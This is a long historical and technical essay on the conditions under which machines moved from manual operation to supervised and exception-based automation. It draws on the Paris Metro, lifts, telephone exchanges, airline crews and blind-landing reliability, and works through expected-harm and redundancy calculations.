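# The conditions for moving from manual operation to supervised automation

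## The three stages and the three conditions

Automation is the transfer to a machine of work that a person used to do. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control, defines it similarly and adds that the transfer may be partial. Lifts, telephone exchanges, aircraft, metro trains and, more recently, cars and software have all been automated to some degree, seldom all at once. Typically a person first works the machine by hand, later watches it work, and later still attends to it only when something unusual happens.

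The people who approve these steps tend to justify them by saying that the machine rarely fails, that one failure can do only limited damage, and that other equipment and staff have taken over what the operator used to do. Whether companies actually take the steps for these reasons or for others is a historical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

### One metro line in three stages

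Line 1 of the Paris Metro opened in 1900 and has passed through all three stages. For its first seventy years it ran under manual operation, in which a person performs or approves each action and the machine only assists. The operator was the driver, who set the train's speed, braked it into each station and watched the track ahead. Safety equipment that activates only when a driver exceeds a limit does not change the stage, because the driver still controls the train.

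*Automation of Paris' oldest metro line* (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012) records that the line received automatic train control in 1972. Equipment on board exchanged signals with equipment on the ground and worked the motors and brakes, while the driver stayed in the cab. This is supervised automation, in which the machine acts by itself while a person watches continuously, corrects its failures and can take over. *Automatisation du métro et qualité de service* (Foot, 1988), a study of the Paris and Lyon metros, describes how automatic driving turned drivers on full-sized metros into watchers of the equipment and the public, but did not allow the companies to do without them.

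Driverless trains began carrying passengers on Line 1 on 3 November 2011 and ran the whole service by the end of 2012. The line now works under exception oversight, in which people set limits, handle the cases the system refers to them and audit afterwards, but do not watch each action. British guidance for such trains, the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), illustrates this work. If something blocks the doors, they reopen and try to close again. After a set number of attempts, an alarm goes off in the control room, and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. Before letting the train move, that person must record the suspected cause, how staff resolved it, and that it is safe to continue. Controllers need not be involved in departures where the doors close properly.

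Engineers often describe the same distinctions in terms of a control loop. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), a NASA researcher's paper on pilots and controllers, describes a person as "in the loop" when directly controlling the machine and "on the loop" when only supervising it but ready to step in. A person out of the loop has no control and sometimes no feedback, like the owner of a coffee maker who sets the timer and goes to bed. Manual operation therefore puts a person in the loop, and supervised automation puts them on it. Exception oversight has no exact counterpart, because a metro controller is out of the loop for an ordinary departure and back in it when the doors jam.

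Barshi regards being on the loop as the difficult position, mainly because human attention fades when there is nothing to do. "On the loop" describes a person's job, which they may not be doing at a given moment. Barshi gives the example of Tesla drivers who have slept at the wheel while the car followed the lane and the vehicle in front.

Tasks on the same machine can also be at different stages. Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation* describes a semi-automatic train on which the system controls speed and braking, but the driver starts the train, operates the doors and deals with emergencies. The driving has reached supervised automation, while the doors are still operated manually.

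### The scales, and what they leave out

Several professions have developed finer scales. The best known has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the later version that the National Research Council reprints, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, always at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if the computer decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer ignores the human altogether.

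Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. A hospital system might collect and analyse readings by itself while a doctor still chooses every treatment.

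Railways use Grades of Automation. *Automated metros*, from the metro operators' association UITP, explains them as a division of basic functions between staff and system. Grade 0 is a tram driven by sight in street traffic, and grade 4 is a train with no operating staff on board. For cars, the standards body SAE International has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself wherever a person could). These grades and levels correspond roughly to the three stages.

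| Stage | Place in the loop | Sheridan and Verplank | Rail grade | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | In | 1–5 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Supervised automation | On | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Exception oversight | Out, until the system refers a case | 7–9 | 3–4 | 4–5 |

SAE level 3 falls between supervised automation and exception oversight, because the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to. Level 10 of the older scale is beyond all three stages, because nobody can intervene.

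All these scales describe who does what, but none of them measures risk. The National Research Council remarks that most people would accept a washing machine at level 7 or higher but would want a baby-sitting robot at level 1 or 2. The difference comes entirely from how much harm a mistake would do, which the definitions of the levels leave out, so the council plots risk on a separate axis. The rail grades leave out risk too. When Lyon decided in 1985 to make its Line D fully automatic, construction had been under way for two years, and Foot notes that the design had no platform doors. Paris fitted such doors at every station on Line 1. Both designs count as grade 4, although a passenger could fall onto the track much more easily on Line D.

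### A formula for the harm

Comparing risks needs a quantity that the scales do not supply. A simple one is the harm to expect from each use of a system:

**expected harm = failure rate × (1 − catch probability) × damage per uncaught failure**

The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a landing, a mile or a task. The catch probability is the chance that a person or a protective device stops a failure before it does harm, so one minus this probability is the share of failures that get through. The last term is the average damage those failures do. If a metro's doors trap someone once in a million departures, and the driver or a sensor notices 99 times in 100, then one departure in 100 million goes ahead with a person trapped. Multiplying that rate by the average damage in such a case gives the expected harm per departure.

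Each of the three conditions acts mainly on one term. Evidence of reliability concerns the failure rate. Monitors raise the catch probability, as does supporting infrastructure, meaning the equipment, communications and staff that do what the operator used to do. On Line 1, equipment directly replaced the driver's vigilance. Churchill (2012), the project's director, explains in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* that on a conventional line the driver watches for people caught between the train and the platform doors, whereas an automatic line needs devices to detect them. The blast radius, which is how much damage one failure can do before someone stops it and how much of that damage is irreversible, sets the third term. The division is not exact, because platform doors also prevent falls and so lower the failure rate.

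Because the terms multiply, a tenfold improvement in any one of them reduces the harm tenfold if the others stay the same. But a monitor has little reason to stay alert when the machine rarely fails, so lowering the failure rate can also lower the probability that the monitor catches a failure.

The third term refers only to uncaught failures, which may cost far more than the average failure. Suppose that of every 1,000 failures, 999 cost £1 each and one costs £1 million, and that a monitor catches all the small ones and misses the large one. The catch probability is 99.9%. Anyone who puts the average cost of all failures, about £1,001, into the formula will estimate the remaining harm at about £1 per failure. The true figure is £1,000, because the one failure that gets through is the expensive one. A catch probability from tests on common, minor faults is therefore of little use unless the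 monitor catches rare, serious ones equally well.

An average also treats one accident that kills a hundred people as equal to a hundred accidents that kill one each, though regulators and the public often do not. The average means little on its own, and the natural comparison is with the harm under the previous arrangement. The Office of Rail and Road uses this test when a technical system replaces a human function, and expects safety at least as good as the humans achieved.

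### When the less reliable system is the safer one to leave alone

In a hypothetical office, one program sorts incoming email into folders and misfiles one message in 100. The recipient finds the message and moves it back, losing perhaps 10p worth of time. A second program pays suppliers' invoices and sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, permanently losing £5,000. Nobody watches either program, so the catch probability is zero.

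- Email sorter: 0.01 × 1 × £0.10 = £0.001 per message
- Invoice payer: 0.0001 × 1 × £5,000 = £0.50 per payment

The invoice program is a hundred times more reliable and does five hundred times more harm per task.

Suppose an employee can check either program's work for 5p per item. Checking the email sorter would save at most a tenth of a penny per message, so it would cost at least fifty times what it saved. Checking the payments would save 45p for each 5p spent, even if the employee caught only nine errors in ten. It therefore makes sense to use exception oversight for the sorter and have a person watch the payments, although ranking the programs by reliability alone would lead to the opposite arrangement.

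The company could still stop checking payments if it changed one of the other terms. To match the sorter's expected harm through reliability, the invoice program would have to err only once in five million payments, and showing that it did would take many millions of payments. It would be easier to make most errors reversible by holding each payment for a day so that the company can recall it. If recall works in 998 cases out of 1,000, the average loss per error falls from £5,000 to £10, and the expected harm falls to the same £0.001 with no change in the program's accuracy.

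### The pattern as a hypothesis

The historical claim is that a system moves from one stage to the next when its reliability, blast radius and supporting infrastructure together keep the expected harm no higher than at the previous stage. This is common advice, but the advice isn't evidence that railways were actually automated this way. In a review summarised by David Bickell in the trade magazine *Rail Engineer*, for example, specialists at Lloyd's Register Rail recommend that a railway start with a control centre that people can run by hand, add simple automation and decision support, and automate fully only where that support has proved highly reliable.

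Some cases fit the sequence poorly. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 as a driverless system, so the line never had a manual stage, although the city had by then run trains by hand for over a century. The conditions also do not explain why anyone wanted to automate. In air traffic control, the pressure came from demand. The National Research Council expected large increases in traffic and ruled out recruiting more controllers to cover ever smaller sectors of airspace.

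The pressure to automate Line 1 was largely about money and service. Fourtune and colleagues, presenting the project for RATP, which runs the Metro, put the saving at 30% of the cost of running each car one kilometre and expected it to repay the investment in under ten years. According to Churchill, RATP chose this line because it was the only one where all the components to be replaced had reached the end of their lives at the same time. Labour mattered as much, and Fourtune and colleagues state that RATP went ahead only once it had settled the social issues. Management signed a first agreement with the unions in July 2004 and two more in December 2007. The presentation also lists a safety requirement that the system be better than the driver "in all fields", so the engineers had to analyse every safety task that drivers performed. A plausible reading is that the change could not happen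 without meeting the safety conditions, and that cost and labour relations determined its timing and the choice of line.

An earlier episode in Paris is harder to interpret. RATP and a signalling company tested automatic driving on a 750-metre shuttle track for four years from 1952, then stopped. An RATP engineer later wrote that the trial had been conclusive but that nobody felt a clear need for automation. Foot finds this explanation thin and argues that the traction department, from its drivers to its engineers, owed its standing to driving skill. On this account, RATP dropped or confined to one line the innovations that threatened that skill or the department's independence. Rubber tyres, which made trains faster and left the driver in charge, spread to several lines. From 1978 RATP restored some manual driving, partly because the unions had demanded it.

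The official verdict of "conclusive" probably covered the driving equipment but not the system around it. A trial on a short shuttle track could show little about reliability on a crowded line with many stations, and the central control room that Line 1 would need for automatic running did not open until 1967. If the trial did meet the conditions, labour and organisation held automation back for more than a decade after it was ready.

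## How lifts, telephone exchanges and cockpits lost operators

The cost of employing drivers gave the Paris Metro's management a reason to automate, but the drivers' status held automation back. The same two factors shaped the disappearance of lift operators, telephone operators and flight engineers.

### Lifts

Operators of early lifts started and slowed the car, brought it level with the landing and worked the doors. They also kept passengers clear of the closing doors, drove past waiting people when the car was full, and dealt with breakdowns. Engineers automated these duties one at a time over about seventy years.

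The Boston engineer John H. Clark patented a push-button lift control in 1886, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray in the trade magazine *Elevator World*. Push-button lifts suited private houses and small blocks of flats. They did not suit busy offices, because the car answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only at low speeds (Gray, 2023, a later part of the series).

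Automatic levelling removed the limit on speed in the early 1920s. In 1925 three engineers at the lift maker Otis dealt with the other problem through "collective control", in which the car registers every call and stops in turn for everyone travelling its way. *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes two versions, with patent applications filed a few months apart. In the first, a form of supervised automation, an operator rode in the car but only pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors, started the car and could stop it with a switch in an emergency. The second version had no operator, but large office buildings kept their operators for another 25 years.

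The doors were probably one reason lifts kept their operators. Door interlocks, which hold the car still while a door is open and keep the shaft door locked when the car is elsewhere, date back to at least 1884, according to Elevator World's *A History of Elevator Doors*. But an interlock does not stop a door from closing on somebody. Passengers in the operatorless lifts of the 1920s worked the doors by hand, and Gray suspects that the powered doors of the time seemed unsafe with no operator present. Two Otis engineers wrote in a 1952 patent, quoted in Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices*, that an attendant who starts the car "also acts as a guard" against a closing door. Sensors took over this job. Westinghouse advertised light beams across the doorway in 1932, and by the 1950s lifts could have an electric field that reopened the doors when a body came within four inches of them.

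Other equipment took over operators' remaining duties. The engineer Charles Lerch designed a sprung floor that sensed how much of its area passengers occupied, so that a full car would ignore further calls. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes a 1954 Westinghouse system for emergencies, with a red stop button, an alarm bell to summon the building's engineer and a recorded voice that told passengers what to do. One magazine reported that passengers could also speak to the engineer through the car's loudspeaker.

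In a popular account, a strike brought about the change to driverless lifts. Gizmodo, for example, writes that "everything changed" for the driverless lift in 1945. *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a report from New York in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, says that some 11,000 lift operators and other maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings on 24 September 1945. Time put the number of strikers at 15,000. By the second day, about 250,000 clothing workers were idle because they would not cross picket lines or climb dozens of flights of stairs, according to the Timaru Herald's *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945). The operators' union, 32BJ SEIU, says in *Our History* that the strike lasted six days and that about 1.5 million people stayed away from work.

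The dates only weakly support the idea that the 1945 strike in New York led owners to replace lift operators. The same union had struck in 1934 and 1936, and owners had kept their operators. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) dates the Otis self-service system to 1950 and Elevator World puts its launch in late 1952, at least five years after the 1945 strike. According to the archive, the first new office building with the modern self-service lifts was in Dallas, and the next opened in New Orleans a few months later. A more likely explanation for the timing is that depression and war delayed the buildings in which owners would have installed the new lifts. The archive notes that the New Orleans building ended two decades in which the city had put up almost no commercial offices, and a company history, *Otis Elevator Company*, records post-war orders 42% above the previous peak of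 1929. The strike may still have strengthened the case for automation in New York.

Owners had wanted to save operators' wages long before 1945. In 1927 an Otis engineer told a convention of building managers that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. The new office system cost little more to install than the old one. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that it added 2.5% to the installation price in one Illinois building. The safety argument came later. In a 1953 patent application, quoted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, Lerch wrote that automatic lifts were "substantially safer" because doors and levelling no longer depended on human judgment. He may well have been right, but he was an inventor reasoning from the design, and he cited no accident counts.

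In 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor who thought operatorless lifts impractical in busy offices, applied for a patent on a system that would move operators to a ground-floor console, where they would watch each car by television and dispatch it remotely. Passengers were also wary. In 1954 *The New Yorker* reported that operators would go on running most of the new automatic lifts until owners believed that tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. The operator's remaining job in these lifts was to reassure people. Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* reports that the economist James Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, lift operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation.

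### Telephone exchanges

Safety cannot explain why telephone operators lasted so long, because a misrouted call injures nobody. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, put its first dial telephones into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on an island off California. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used the company's archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the change took 90 years.

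The operator's main task was to connect two telephones by plugging a cord into a switchboard. In a large city, one operator answered the caller and a second, usually at another board, rang the person at the other end. At peak times the first might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. Operators also did much other work, and AT&T had to find a new way to handle each part of it.

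| What operators did | What AT&T did instead |
|---|---|
| Connected local calls | Dial pulses moved switches at the exchange |
| Recognised exchanges by name | Letters on the dial let callers enter the exchange as a three-character prefix |
| Timed calls and wrote billing tickets | Other staff took on the work |
| Showed callers how to get through | Advertising, films and demonstrations taught people to dial |
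| Handled long-distance, information and emergency calls | Operators continued to do so |

AT&T's first trials of mechanical switching, in the early 1900s, showed neither savings nor better service, mainly because manual service was already fast and accurate. Machines took about another decade to match operators on connection times and errors. In 1917 the company advised its regional subsidiaries to mechanise local service in large cities. Its engineers supported this advice with comparisons of speed, accuracy, cost and customer opinion, and they expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that in smaller cities the number of operators fell by nearly half after the change. Because the two figures cover different places, the gap between them does not prove the forecast wrong.

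Switching was hard to automate alone because billing, buildings, numbering, directories and handsets all assumed that a person would connect the call. Feigenbaum and Gross express this in a simple model. Each of the firm's activities combines a task of its own with one shared task, which here is switching:

**cost of an activity = 1 − ½α(s + t) − βm**

Here *s* is 1 if the firm has automated switching and 0 if not, and *t* is 1 if the activity's own task is automated and 0 if not. The term *m* is 1 if both tasks are manual or both are automatic. The saving from automating both tasks is α, and the saving from having them match is β.

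Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. With everything manual, the activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates switching alone, it saves 0.10 on switching but loses the 0.15 saving from matching, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65. Whenever β is more than half of α, automating only the central task raises running costs, even if the machine is free. To lower its running costs, such a firm has to automate every task at once and pay the fixed cost for each.

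The model explains the first thirty years better than the next sixty, when AT&T already knew what changes to make. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the later delay to town size. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately expensive in big cities, while small towns had much less to gain from machines. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least partly converted, compared with 31% of cities ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the rest.

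However, independent telephone companies first installed Strowger's switches in small rural exchanges, where they struggled to staff the switchboard at night. A machine could evidently save money even in a very small exchange if the alternative was to employ someone to wait for a handful of calls.

Another possible explanation for AT&T's slow automation is that, as a regulated monopoly, it had no competitors. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that its regulators allowed a return on capital, which encouraged spending on machinery, and that Britain and Australia were equally slow. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. But state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison suggests that American regulation was not the cause but doesn't show how competition would have affected the pace of automation.

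Labour was one of AT&T's main motives from the start. Company documents from the 1910s record complaints about rising wages and a shortage of suitable operators, and by 1930 one observer warned that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. But expensive labour does not seem to explain where AT&T automated first, since cities where more young women had jobs were no quicker to convert once Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for population. The pressure came from the company's own growth. Their companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that later generations of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work expanded. But operators who lost their jobs were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working.

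### Cockpits

Long-distance airliners of the 1940s often carried five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines removed the radio operator first, once pilots could speak to the ground instead of relying on Morse code. Navigators stayed on many ocean routes until the 1960s and 1970s, when airlines fitted inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements.

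The removal of the flight engineer was the most disputed of these changes. The fullest record of it is the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). Pan American began carrying mechanics in 1933, because aircraft broke down at remote stops where nobody else could repair them. Engineers later also managed engine power and fuel. By 1947 the airlines were arguing that domestic flights no longer needed any of this work. But after a series of accidents, American regulators decided in 1948 to require an engineer on every airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes).

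In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and approved the DC-9 for two pilots. It approved the Boeing 737 for two in 1967, but unions could still bargain for a third person. Arbitrators required one on United Air Lines' 737s in 1970. In 1971 another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly 737s with two pilots because its Hawaiian routes had light traffic and good weather, in effect approving two pilots for a limited operating domain. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the pilots' union ALPA, gives a different account, stating that Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, partly because of union policy.

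The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for two pilots in 1980. President Reagan appointed the task force as part of a deal that averted a pilots' walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its members, a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general, had 120 days to finish their work.

They looked first at accidents on American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

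| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports. They concluded that the two records were statistically indistinguishable and that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe".

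The last step is too strong. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could plausibly have been anywhere from half the three-person rate to about 40% above it. The figures rule out a very large increase in accident risk from removing the engineer, but not a moderate one. The aircraft also differed in size, age and routes.

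The task force found mixed evidence on how useful the third person was as a monitor. When three-person crews reported near collisions in which there was still time to act, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. Two-person crews also appeared to report more departures from their assigned altitude. But when accident investigators studied 12 poor landing approaches by three-person crews, they found that the third member had warned the pilot in only two. McLucas and colleagues thought that larger crews were harder to coordinate, and that the remedy for distraction was to keep irrelevant duties out of the cockpit.

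The DC-9-80 had also taken over some of the pilots' work. The FAA counted ten design changes since the previous model that reduced workload, nine of which removed a task from the pilots. The manufacturer timed each remaining task and flew the aircraft on realistic airline schedules, simulating equipment failures and the incapacitation of a pilot. The union objected that timing physical tasks misses mental effort. The task force accepted this, but found that nobody had a better established method. It also rejected the union's proposal to test every new aircraft with both crew sizes, because differences between individual crews would hide any effect of the third person.

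The outcome depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof. The task force concluded that adding a third member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". If it had instead required the airlines to prove that removing the engineer did no harm, the same inconclusive data could have supported keeping the engineer. By contrast, arbitrators in the United case had thought that a third person would make the 737 safer while it was new.

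Airlines had a financial interest in smaller crews and unions in larger ones, but McLucas and colleagues believed that both sides were sincere about safety. They noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Safety evidence did affect the decision here, because a regulator had to approve each aircraft, but the regulator was responding to designs that manufacturers had already drawn up for two people. Labour agreements then determined when each airline made the change. ALPA now opposes proposals to go below two pilots, which it describes as cost-cutting.

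### When nobody can react in time

Lifts moved through the stages in roughly the expected order. Cockpits moved only as far as supervision, since two pilots still watch the automation. Local telephone calls skipped supervision. AT&T had no employee check that dialled calls reached the right number, because callers would notice a mistake and could dial again. Each failure did so little damage that the expected harm didn't justify paying for a monitor.

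Other automatic systems run unsupervised because a person monitoring them would react too slowly. Lifts had one such system a century before they lost their operators. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated a brake that gripped the guide rails by itself when the hoisting rope gave way. An operator could not have stopped a falling car by hand, so the brake had no manual version.

Automatic emergency braking in cars also acts too quickly for a driver to supervise it effectively. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before the brakes engage, and hard braking takes about another 12 metres, for a total of 33. With a system that reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4 metres before braking and stops in about 16. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead and the system fails, a driver who waited to see whether it would work has almost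 no chance of braking in time, so supervision adds almost nothing.

Nuclear reactors need automatic shutdown because their power can rise faster than an operator can understand the instruments. American design rules require the protection system to start by itself. Many safety analyses assume no help from the operators for the first ten to thirty minutes after a serious fault.

In these examples, a single protective action skipped a stage, not a whole job. Operators still run the reactor and drivers still drive the car. The automated action moves the system towards a safer state, usually by stopping it, which limits the harm from a false alarm. A car that brakes for no reason can still cause a collision behind it, so designers make the system wait until a crash is close. The first reactor, built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942, had an automatic safety rod that dropped when radiation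 passed a set level. On the day of the first chain reaction, the team had set the level too low, and the rod shut the reactor down during the morning's tests. Enrico Fermi, who was in charge, sent everyone to lunch, and they finished the experiment that afternoon.

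## Showing that a system is reliable enough

An airliner landing in thick fog poses the same problem as emergency braking in a car. The pilot sees the runway only in the last seconds, too late to correct a badly placed aircraft, so the catch probability is close to zero and safety depends almost entirely on the failure rate. British engineers of the 1950s and 1960s set a maximum acceptable failure rate, and then had to find a way to show that their system met it.

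### Landing without seeing the runway

The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* reports that the engineer F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1930 that air transport in fog was already practicable but involved "an element of risk". The Second World War made the problem urgent, because British bombers sometimes came home to find all their airfields fogged in. In 1945 and 1946 the government formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit to solve it.

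The radio beams of the time guided an aircraft accurately only down to about 200 feet (60 metres), where the pilot had to see the runway or climb away. The unit's engineers laid a mile-long cable along each side of the runway, and a detector in the aircraft used the cables' signals to find the centreline. The autopilot used a new radio altimeter, accurate to about two feet near the ground, to determine when to raise the nose and slow the descent before touchdown. Charnley, the unit's superintendent, describes this in *Blind Landing* as a single-channel system, meaning it had no backup.

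The unit first demonstrated the complete system in July 1950. By October 1958 it had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings, a figure that also appears in newsreel papers held by Learning on Screen. Charnley reported tests in all weathers and claimed that the system landed more precisely than a pilot.

Precision in 2,000 landings was still far short of the required standard of at most one accident in ten million landings. *Breaking through the 106 barrier* (Howard, 1992) lists a March 1960 paper on how reliable the equipment needed to be, which Howard, an avionics engineer, wrote with G. S. Bishop for the Air Registration Board, the British body that certified aircraft. The board issued a working document in 1961 but was slow to turn it into formal rules. Mayes (1968) wrote in *Autolanding and Safety* that the requirements still consisted of technical notes and drafts, because the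 board did not want to invent arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

American officials had favoured giving pilots better instruments and keeping them in the control loop down to the ground. In 1961 the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to the unit's base at Bedford, where engineers installed the British system and tested it. After more flights at Atlantic City, the agency became a strong supporter of automatic landing. But *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) describes an FAA programme that was still testing whether pilots could land by instruments alone. The DC-7 trials could not have settled whether the system was safe enough, since a few dozen or even a few thousand good landings are weak evidence about a failure that should happen only once in ten million landings.

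### The rule of three

Suppose each landing has the same small probability *p* of ending in an accident, and that landings are independent of each other. The probability of *n* landings in a row without an accident is then

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

A large *p* makes a long accident-free run unlikely. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

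**p ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true accident rate were higher than 3/n, *n* landings in a row without an accident would happen less than one time in 20. Drug regulators use the same rule when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, its origin is unknown, though it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

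For 2,000 landings the rule gives an upper limit of about 1 accident in 670 landings, 15,000 times the target. The gap narrowed only slowly as more landings were recorded. The aviation minister, Julian Amery, told Parliament that the system had made over 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962). By 1980 the Trident, the British airliner that brought automatic landing into regular service, had made more than 50,000 automatic landings.

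| Landings, assuming no accidents | Upper limit on accident rate | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (test aircraft, 1958) | 1 in 670 landings | 15,000 |
| 10,000 (all aircraft, 1962) | 1 in 3,300 landings | 3,000 |
| 50,000 (Trident, 1980) | 1 in 17,000 landings | 600 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million landings | 1 |

The Trident fleet took about fifteen years to make its 50,000 automatic landings. At that pace it would have needed about 9,000 years to make 30 million. One accident during that time would have raised the requirement to about 47 million.

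These limits also depend on noticing every failure and classifying it correctly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. In 1956, one of the landing unit's Canberra jets lost an engine while returning from tests and crashed on the approach, killing the pilot and the scientist in charge of the project. The landing system did not cause the crash, so leaving the crash out of the count would be reasonable. But if engineers can explain away each accident as it happens, a record without failures is weak evidence that the system is reliable.

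### Measuring scatter instead of counting accidents

Engineers can use the scatter of touchdown points in test landings, not just the number of accidents, to estimate how often an aircraft would miss the runway. Regulators now rely on this method. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the European aviation regulator's current standard, limits the chance of the outer wheels touching down more than 21 metres from the centreline to one in a million. The manufacturer shows that an aircraft meets this limit mostly by simulating landings with different winds, weights, radio signals and other conditions. It then typically flies about 100 real landings to check that the simulation is accurate.

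A simplified calculation shows why 100 landings may or may not be enough. If the outer wheels are 5 metres from the middle of the aircraft, the aircraft can be up to 16 metres off the centreline. If sideways errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, only one landing in a million falls more than 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation therefore has to be 3.3 metres or less.

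A hundred landings would measure that standard deviation to within about 14%. If the true value were 14% higher, the chance of landing too far out would be about 18 in a million instead of one in a million. Nearly all of the hundred landings would also fall within three standard deviations, so they would provide almost no evidence about whether the bell curve still holds at 4.9. That evidence has to come from the simulation, so its model of gusts and faulty signals matters more than the number of flights.

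This method covers a system that is working normally. Equipment faults need a separate calculation.

### Three channels and what they share

An autopilot with one channel fails when that channel fails. With two channels, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which channel is wrong, so it usually disconnects and hands control to the pilot. That is of little use ten metres above a runway in fog. The Trident therefore had three channels. If one differed from the other two, the system disconnected it and continued the landing with the two that agreed. Engineers call a system that can finish its job after a fault "fail-operational".

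If each channel fails with probability *q* during a landing, and the failures are independent, then the chance that at least two fail is

**3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 3q²**

The factor of 3 is the number of possible pairs of channels. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 landings, the result is 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 33 million. That is three times better than the target, even if every double failure causes an accident.

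The advantage for testing is just as large. Engineers now have to show only that each channel fails less than once in 10,000 landings, rather than that the whole system fails less than once in ten million. By the rule of three, this takes 30,000 failure-free trials of a channel, which three identical channels would accumulate in 10,000 landings.

The period in which a failure matters is also short. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, manufacturers calculate failure probabilities for a fail-operational system over the descent from 200 feet to touchdown, because a crew that learns of a fault earlier can abandon the approach. At a typical 700 feet a minute, the descent takes about 17 seconds. A channel that broke down on average once every 50 hours would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in that time. Manufacturers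 must add the probability of hidden faults that were present before the descent began.

More channels also mean more faults overall. With these figures, the chance that at least one of the three fails during a landing is three times that of a single channel. Early Trident systems also disconnected working channels until engineers allowed a little slack in the switches that compared them.

The weak point of the calculation is the assumption of independence. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once, such as a shared power supply or the same mistake in three copies of a program. If a fraction β of each channel's failures is of this kind, the chance of losing the system becomes approximately

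**3q² + βq**

Suppose β is 1%. The common-cause term is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million landings. This is ten times the target and over thirty times the risk of two independent failures. Making every channel ten times more reliable would reduce the independent term a hundredfold but the common-cause term only tenfold, which would bring the system just to the target with no margin. To meet the target with the original channels, engineers would have to keep β below about 0.07%, so that fewer than one channel failure in 1,400 had a common cause.

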